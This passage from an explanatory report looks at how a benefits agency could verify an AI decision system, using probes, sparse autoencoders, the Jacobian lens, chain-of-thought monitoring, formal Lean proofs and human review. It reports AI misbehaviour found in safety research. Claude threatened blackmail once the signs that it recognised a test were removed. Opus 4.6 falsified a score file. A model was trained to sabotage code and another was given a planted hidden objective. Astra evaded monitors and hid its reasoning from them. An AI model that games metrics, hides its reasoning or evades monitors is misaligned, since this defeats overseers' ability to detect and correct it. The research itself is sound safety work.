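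An alarm means that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples the researchers used, but the resemblance may come from something other than deception. If most of those examples were about money, the probe may have learned to detect money, which would make it useless on benefit claims. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a probe can give reproducible readings without identifying the part of the computation that matters.

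If the probe flags nothing, the managers learn only that the activations did not resemble those examples. A model that interprets every ambiguous payslip in whichever way saves the agency money might never state anything false, so a probe for deceptive statements would have nothing to detect.

Probes can still detect events that never appear in the output. Seth and Sankarapu cite research that used probes on large reasoning models and found that a signal predicting refusal dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began. A tester who read only the answer would see that the model had complied, but not that it had been on course to refuse.

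### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its makers trained it to find. To look for things nobody has thought of, researchers need a list of what the model represents, and they can't get one by examining its neurons (the individual units of the network) one at a time. Amodei says most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (researchers call this *superposition*), so each neuron has to help represent many of them.

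A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It learns to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few entries from a very large dictionary. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, each entry, called a *feature*, tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one labelled "genres of music that express discontent". Another AI system wrote the labels because there were too many features for a human team to read through.

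Suppose researchers find that a feature labelled "reducing payments" is active whenever version 4.2 reads a disability claim. This is a lead, but they still need to check that the label is right and that the feature affects the decision. If they find no such feature, they have learned very little. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features are at most 3% of the total.

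Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than linear probes, or even random baselines, in some practical comparisons cited by Seth and Sankarapu. Another study they cite casts doubt on whether automatically labelled features can detect deception. Linear probes, which are simpler, seem to work better when the problem is already known and there are examples of it.

### Changing the activations

A pattern that probes or autoencoders find inside a model may have no effect on the model's output, just as a boiler's warning light comes on when the boiler overheats, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't cool the boiler. To test this, researchers change the pattern while the model is running and see what happens to the output.

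The most developed recent example is Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This work from Anthropic introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers measured how small nudges to the activations at one layer change the activations at the last layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

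word scores = U · norm(J · a)

Here a is the set of activations at the chosen layer, J is the table of averaged effects, norm is a rescaling step, and U is the model's table for converting final activations into word scores. Averaging separates the model's general readiness to output a word from how it uses that word in one particular prompt.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers edited the patterns the lens found. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language,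 continent and currency. Results like these show that the patterns help to produce the answers, which observation alone could not show.

Anthropic used the same method to study models that recognise tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related patterns and reran the scenario, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

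This is good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's restraint depended on recognising the test, and running the scenario more times could not have provided it. It's not conclusive, because removing patterns can disturb a network in other ways. An auditor repeating the experiment on another model should also remove unrelated patterns of about the same size and check that doing so does not lead to blackmail.

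The lens has also been useful in a pre-release audit. Claude Opus 4.6, given the task of improving a system's performance score, edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. The edited file already showed that something was wrong, and the lens reading helped with the harder question of whether the edit was a mistake. In another test, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary programming requests, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of the model's responses, but it showed no such words for an unmodified model.

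When the lens shows nothing suspicious, it may have missed something. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. It mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern the lens had found for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, but when told to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed how Claude named the language but didn't affect whatever Claude used to write in it.

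That could matter a lot to the agency. If version 4.2 picked up a habit in training of refusing badly spelled applications more often, the habit might work the way writing Spanish does, without a word such as "spelling" appearing in the lens.

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's research on its own models. Anthropic has published the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so readers don't have to trust the company entirely about the method. But only someone with Claude's weights can repeat the findings about Claude.

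Because each tool can mislead, Seth and Sankarapu want developers to support a claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an intervention that identifies which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison showing that the pattern emerged during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware, using pass marks set in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and would publish the result even if the model failed. They think that probes and smaller interventions are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison is harder because it requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which developers may not want to hand over. The scheme also accepts only claims that a test can decide, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, so it would not cover a claim that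 a model has no hidden objective.

### A search for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model to find out whether auditors could discover it. As Amodei describes the exercise, a "red team" gave the model a fault and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

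Seth and Sankarapu treat this exercise as the main positive case for evidence from a model's internals, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without them. But the team that did worse also couldn't see the training data, and reading the data is a powerful way to find out what a model learned. The exercise is strong evidence that more access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that interpretability made the difference.

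The blue teams also knew that something was wrong, so a team that found nothing could conclude that it had failed. If the agency's researchers find nothing in version 4.2, they will not know whether they missed something or there was nothing to find. Repeating the game with some untouched models mixed in would help, partly by showing how often auditors report an objective that nobody planted.

### What a guarantee would take

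All of this evidence is probabilistic. Stronger evidence would be a mathematical proof, based on an understanding of the model's internals, that its performance cannot fall below some level. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for some very small models.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. Each model had a single layer. They found that a model gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to most.

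One way to prove how accurate a model is would be to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that used their explanation of how the model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a level of performance that is guaranteed even in the worst case. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume that the missing part lowers performance as much as possible, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

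| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the model's structure to check only simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 70.2% | 2 million |
| A similar proof with cruder estimates of the errors | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The second proof is impressive because it loses less than five percentage points while needing about four million times less calculation. The last proof is valid but useless. All four proofs are about the same models, which get nearly every answer right.

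Gross and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that add up. If a hundred steps are each off by one unit in a random direction, the total error is usually about ten, because most of the errors cancel. Unless a proof shows why they cancel, it has to allow for a total of a hundred. In the real models, the worst case for one component was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

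This is a serious obstacle for large models, because errors can build up across their many layers. Checking every input instead is not feasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Another obstacle is that nobody has defined "having no hidden objective" as exactly as "name the largest number" defines a task.

### The 2027 target

Amodei's 2025 essay was much more optimistic. He hoped for a kind of brain scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems". His own forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, in 2026 or 2027.

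Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the way to get highly reliable safeguards. He explained why he had changed his mind in a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). People usually argue for interpretability on the grounds that a deceptive model can fake its outputs. Nanda accepts this but thinks they then fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside whatever clean structure researchers find. And to show that a model is free of deception, researchers would have to decide how much of the model they need to understand, which might be 99% or 99.99%.

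One commenter on the post suggested that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could then run only the part they understood and discard the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it addressed. Nanda added that many pieces which each make sense might still combine in ways nobody foresees. A more hopeful commenter thought auditors could do without a complete inventory if they could tell whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be easier, but it assumes that the part auditors can see is representative of the rest.

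Nanda's team has since given up trying to understand models completely, in favour of methods it can test on practical tasks (Nanda, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, December 2025). One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's earlier work on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise tests, where simple changes to activations had worked better than complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that probes were a "really boring technique" that works. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

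The results of 2026 partly support both Amodei and Nanda. A tool that reads unwritten concepts in a commercial model, and helps in a real audit before release, is the kind of progress Amodei hoped for. But these successes don't show that the tools can catch "most model problems", because nobody knows how many faults they missed in the same models. In some cases researchers had planted the fault, and in others they already had suspicious behaviour to explain. Nanda still seems to have the stronger argument about reliability, at least when the claim is that a model has no faults.

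He still wants the work to be one layer among several, and it could be valuable even if it is no more accurate than the others. If a behavioural test and an internal test each catch 70% of faulty models, 30% get through when both tests miss the same models, but only 9% when their misses are independent. A probe may fail for different reasons from a behavioural test, such as a poor choice of training examples. The managers therefore gain more by adding a different kind of check than another of the same kind.

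### Reading the model's written reasoning

Auditors can also use the chain of thought that many current models write, which they can read without a probe. It is informative because a model working near the limit of its ability usually has to write down intermediate steps to use them later, so the text is part of the computation and not just a report on it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The advantage is greatest where an honest mistake and a deliberate one look alike. For example, version 4.2 might refuse a claimant because it misread her payslip or because it was trying to save money. The decision would be the same, but the model's reasoning may show which happened. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that work, reports that asking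 the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about those too improves monitoring further.

A suspicious passage in a model's chain of thought is a strong lead that an auditor can check against the file. A clean chain of thought is reassuring only if the model would have needed to write down its reasons for misbehaving, and the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

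In September 2026 OpenAI reported that *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour, had become weaker. The company tests it with three kinds of monitor. One reads the chain of thought, another sees only the actions and outputs, and the third sees everything. The system card reports that Astra's chains of thought contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card as saying that the monitor that sees everything also did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths.

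Part of the explanation seems to be that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning. With its written reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When a model can do a task without written reasoning, it can also do something wrong in that task without writing about it.

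Astra can also change its chain of thought on request. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks that included simple instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, which was good news because a chain of thought is better evidence when the model cannot easily adjust it. Forkast reports success rates on such tasks of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

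OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's lower count could also mean that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems unlikely for openly destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise without the chain of thought, but it is harder to rule out for subtler misbehaviour.

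OpenAI is still looking for the cause of the increase in control. Rewarding or punishing the content of the chains of thought during training could have taught the model to write more innocent ones, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not do this to any significant extent. It also says that Astra's architecture does not explain the increase. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes outsiders' separate concern about the architecture, which centers on "looped" transformers. These pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work before writing a word. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

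If models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will depend more on tools that read activations. OpenAI says it is investigating these tools, and its researchers will get some help from Goodfire's work inside the company. OpenAI has also released datasets and code from its monitorability tests so other developers can report results for their own models.

The managers can ask for those results for whichever model version 4.2 is built on. They can also require the supplier to keep the chain of thought behind every decision and show it to the auditor. In a dispute, written reasoning is more useful than a probe reading. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive, and a tribunal hearing a claimant's appeal might well share that doubt. The tribunal would much more readily accept as evidence a sentence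 in the file saying that the claim should fail because the housing budget was overspent.

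## Answers that come with a proof

Tests, audits, signed records and probes provide evidence about the system that gives an answer. For some questions, the user can ignore the system and check the answer itself.

Suppose an AI system says that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. It adds that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The user divides each number by 18 and gets exactly 14 and 11, so 18 is a common divisor. She then checks the identity 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 by computing 1,008 − 990. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it must divide their difference, 18. No number larger than 18 divides 18, so 18 is the greatest common divisor.

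The proof works whoever supplied it. The 4 and the 5 could have come from a mathematician, a broken program or a deceptive model. If the system had given 36 as the answer, dividing 198 by it would have left a remainder. If it had given 9, both divisions would have worked, but the system could not have found whole numbers a and b that make 252a − 198b equal 9, because 252a − 198b is always a multiple of 18. The user has to trust only her own arithmetic and a short argument about divisors.

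### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula developed it in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). They wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program safely without knowing anything about the stranger. It works in four steps:

1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as that a program may read only the memory set aside for it.
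2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The consumer's checker works out, from the program itself, a formula whose truth would guarantee that the program obeys the policy.
4. The checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer runs the program.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, short programs that run in the core of an operating system and pick out the network data that an application needs. Checking a filter's proof took one to three milliseconds, and the computer then ran the filter at full speed with no further safety checks. If an attacker changes the program, the formula to be proved changes too, so the old proof fails unless the altered program also obeys the policy.

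A filter that obeyed the policy could still pick out the wrong data, because the policy covered only safety. The producer also had to write the proof, which was hard. AI systems can now do much of that work, and they are well suited to it because a consumer who receives a bad proof loses only the time it takes to reject it.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *formal proof* is a proof written so that a small program can check every step. Mathematicians write such proofs with programs called proof assistants. The proof assistant AI companies mostly use for mathematics is Lean, which began in 2013. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), says that machine-checkable proofs address a "trust bottleneck" because they let people build on each other's work without first checking it by hand.

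A simple theorem is enough to explain the parts. Define a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The *statement* is that if n is odd, so is n². The *proof* is

n² = (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

which has the form that the definition requires. The *kernel* is the small program at the centre of Lean that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and from earlier steps. If somebody writes 2(2k² + k) + 1 by mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. Finally, the *axioms* are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary work in Lean uses three standard ones.

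People rarely write out every step the kernel needs. They or an AI system use other programs to search for steps and fill in routine algebra. A fault in one of those programs doesn't matter much, because the kernel checks their output. Most authors take their definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it means what was intended.

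### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by one of its models, each with a formal proof that a machine could recheck (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

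The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each with a main result and its variants and consequences. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, which would be roughly 156 of the 372.

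OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors. A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted OpenAI describing the manuscripts as raw research data.

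The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong plus or minus sign in one had invalidated its argument and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, though Infobae's November report credits outside experts. The company also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

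Unpublished failures are also less of a worry with formal proofs than with audits. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The failures don't matter for a result with a valid formal proof of the right statement, because trying again does not make a false statement provable, but they matter a great deal for the other results. If the model solved 300 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, about a fifth, would be wrong. Nobody knows the real rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

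Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and said only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

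One of the most important results concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the proof was still unchecked in late November. The number theorist the newspaper interviewed was glad to have the result, which simplified his work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

The evidence for another major result is much stronger. The result is that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging, and somebody outside OpenAI has rerun the check. For the collection as a whole, Leech and colleagues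 noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Outsiders can't check a proof that a company hasn't published. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics underlying particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That may be responsible, but until they release it, everyone else has to take OpenAI's word that the proof is correct.

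### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

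The next day the two organisations that look after Lean and Mathlib certified it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their communities ran the proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, some of them in other programming languages. Two of the checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers also exported the proof to a form that cannot run as a program, because a Lean file can contain code that interferes with the computer checking it.

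They also had to show that the proof was of the right statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, as part of their work on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is strong protection against a rigged statement, because Loeffler and Stoll did not write theirs to fit his proof.

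Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that the proof uses no extra unproven assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The hypothesis implies OpenAI's October result about the zeta function, so that result is true even if OpenAI's manuscript is wrong.

Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the arguments. Fields Medal winner James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Their unease is reasonable, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from the kernel's check. The check is enough for somebody who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

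### Programs that come with a proof

A formal proof can also show that a program meets its *specification*, the precise statement of what it is supposed to do. Such a proof can cover every input, including those that no one thought to test.

Three benchmarks from 2025 measured how well AI models could write such programs: *VERINA* (Ye, Yan, He and colleagues), *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee, Tsoukalas and colleagues) and *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues). The last uses "vericoding" to mean writing code together with a proof.

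| Benchmark | What the model must write | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks in Lean | A program, a specification and a proof | The best general model got more than 60% of programs right but proved fewer than 5% in one attempt |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks in Lean | A specification equivalent to a hidden one, then a program and a proof | One task solved from start to finish |
| Vericoding, 12,504 tasks in three languages | A program and a proof for a given specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |

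The scores in Dafny and Verus are higher partly because those languages use an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof. This also means their users have to trust more software. Dafny users have to trust the solver and the program that translates code into questions for it, while Lean users mainly have to trust a small kernel.

These scores are now poor evidence of what models can do. According to the timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Models that help with proofs on that scale can probably prove far more than one small program in twenty correct. But success in mathematics doesn't directly predict how well models will do on software, because large programs change often and depend on other programs that have no proofs.

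A program that has been proved correct can still fail when it interacts with unproved software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that spread work across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proofs, such as how the network or the operating system behaves.

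### Models trained to prove their answers

A system can be right and still be unable to prove it. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum tried to train that ability directly in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verification program V, either by sending a single proof or by answering V's questions. The arrangement combines two guarantees:

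- for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover: chance that V accepts y ≤ s
- for questions drawn at random from the usual mix: chance that V accepts the model's answer ≥ 1 − b

Here s and b are small numbers. The first guarantee is about V and holds for any model, including one built to cheat. The second is about the trained model and holds only on average. If the usual mix of questions changes, the model may prove a smaller share of its answers, but V will still accept hardly any wrong ones.

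The researchers trained models in two ways. In the first, the model imitates records of exchanges that V accepted. In the second, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that V accepts. The researchers tested both methods on greatest common divisors, with a proof like the one for 252 and 198.

A small model trained only to answer got 99.8% of the problems right. After imitation training, it still got almost 99% right but could prove only about 60% of its answers. The second method raised that share to about 78%. When the records also included intermediate steps of the calculation, imitation alone raised it to 96%. The user can discard an unproved answer or give it to a person, so the gap between 99% and 60% takes up the user's time but does not expose her to wrong answers.

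This depends entirely on V checking the right thing. Training that rewards acceptance will also reward any trick that gets a useless answer accepted.

### Sorting without losing anyone

The agency wants to handle the oldest applications first, so it asks the supplier for a program that sorts them by date. The specification requires only that the output be in order. The supplier delivers a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid formal proof that it meets the specification on every input. The proof is valid because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order, but the program drops every application, so no claimant gets a decision.

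The managers add that the output must contain every date in the input and no others. A program can still meet this specification by turning the input 3 May, 1 May, 3 May into the output 1 May, 3 May. Every date is there, but two people applied on 3 May and one of them is missing. The specification has to require that each item appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Even then, it doesn't determine which of the two people who applied on 3 May comes first, or require the program to finish before the end of the month.

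One remedy is to test the specification before proving anything. Staff write down some correct outputs and some deliberately wrong ones, such as an empty list and a list with a missing duplicate, and check that the specification accepts the correct outputs and rejects the wrong ones. VERINA scores models' specifications in much this way, and in 2025 the best models got only about half of them right. CLEVER instead requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification, which people write and the model does not see. Both methods find only the mistakes that the examples or the reference specification expose.

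A more subtle mismatch can arise between a formal proof and the written argument that it supposedly confirms. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's Astra model a true statement with a faulty proof:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The proof incorrectly factored the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. When the researchers asked Astra to turn the faulty argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw Lean accept that proof could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

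They found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean version of one bound is weaker than the paper's and requires more information about the function involved. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, the Hindustan Times reports, so anyone who needs only the theorem can probably rely on it. Anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger bound, however, has no formal proof of it.

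Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean. This limit applies to the general case, because ordinary language can be ambiguous in endlessly many ways. An expert can still compare a nine-line statement with the question it is meant to express, and this is much easier when the statement is short and uses standard definitions.

### Hidden axioms and faulty checkers

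Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that makes it accept a step without proof. This is useful while an author is still working, but a finished proof that contains it does not establish the theorem. An author can also add an axiom, and if it contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of any statement, including 1 = 2.

Both tricks are easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A tool called Comparator also takes a trusted file that contains only the statement, and checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement with only the permitted axioms. The official Lean leaderboard, where anyone can submit solutions to a set of difficult problems, uses Comparator to check them automatically. In the Lean Zulip chat archive, a community member recommends publishing such files in advance so that everyone has a clear target. The agency could do the same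 by writing the specification itself and never accepting the supplier's copy.

The checker can also have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Sozeau, Boulier, Forster and colleagues, reports that developers of Coq, an older proof assistant, had found about one critical bug a year in its kernel. People seldom stumble on such a bug, but a model whose training rewards accepted proofs might find one and use it. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each. A formal proof that a checker is correct helps even more, provided that the guarantee covers the program people actually run, which it does not for FlashProve's fast verifier.

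### What the agency can have proved

Most tasks people give AI systems have no specification. For example, nobody has defined "a clear letter" or "a fair summary" precisely enough for a kernel to check. The benefits decision includes some parts that can be specified and others that can't, so the managers have to separate them.

| Part of the decision | Can it come with a proof? |
|---|---|
| Reading the income on a payslip | No, because the question is what a photograph shows |
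| Deciding whether the evidence of income is adequate | No, because the rule leaves this to judgement |
| Calculating the payment from the facts on file | Yes, once someone has written the payment rules as a specification |
| Working out the deadline for an appeal | Yes, in the same way |
| Explaining the decision clearly to the claimant | No, although a program can check that the letter states the right amount and date |

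Take a rule that pays $600 a month, less half of any earnings above $200. For a claimant who earned $320, the system returns $540 and lists the rule and the figures it used:

600 − (320 − 200) ÷ 2 = 540

A small program that the agency controls can check the proof instantly, whichever model produced it. For a single sum, the agency can just recalculate the payment, as the draft contract already requires. A formal proof is more useful for the supplier's payment software as a whole, because it would cover every combination of income, rent and family size, including those no claimant has had yet.

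The specification would be hard to write, because benefit rules contain exceptions and were not written for computers. If the lawyer and the programmer who write it both misunderstand an exception, every payment that depends on that exception will carry a valid proof of the wrong amount. The managers should therefore test the specification on cases that a tribunal has already decided, and publish it so that claimants' advisers can look for mistakes.

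The proof also wouldn't protect the claimant if the system had misread her payslip. If it read $320 as $820, the same rule would give her $290 instead of $540, and the calculation would still pass every check. Somebody has to look at the payslip to catch the mistake.

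## When a person has to do the checking

A person has to check most of what AI systems produce, including letters, summaries and research reports. Checking the work can take far longer than the AI took to produce it. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, language models answered background questions for medical reviews within seconds, and the researchers then spent between ten minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

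### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if the loss it should prevent is larger than its cost:

error rate × chance of catching an error × cost of an error > minutes × cost per minute

Suppose a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour and she needs six minutes to check a decision, so each check costs $4. A wrong decision costs $500 on average, in missed rent, borrowing and staff time for the appeal, and she catches 80% of the wrong ones. She checks 50 decisions a day. (All these numbers are invented.)

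| Error rate | Loss prevented per $4 check | Errors she finds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | Two a day |
| 1% | $4 | Two a week |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | One every five weeks |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a caseworker who catches 80% of mistakes has to check 1,250 decisions, on average, to find one. Most people would start to skim long before that, and their catch rate would fall. A more accurate system can therefore leave claimants worse off. If the system gets 5% of decisions wrong and caseworkers catch 80% of those, 1% of all decisions stay wrong. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 2% but caseworkers relax and catch only 30% of the errors, 1.4% stay wrong.

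The caseworker also spends the six minutes herself, while the claimant bears most of the $500 loss. If she considers only the effects on herself, she will stop checking well before the agency would want her to.

### Explanations that allow a check

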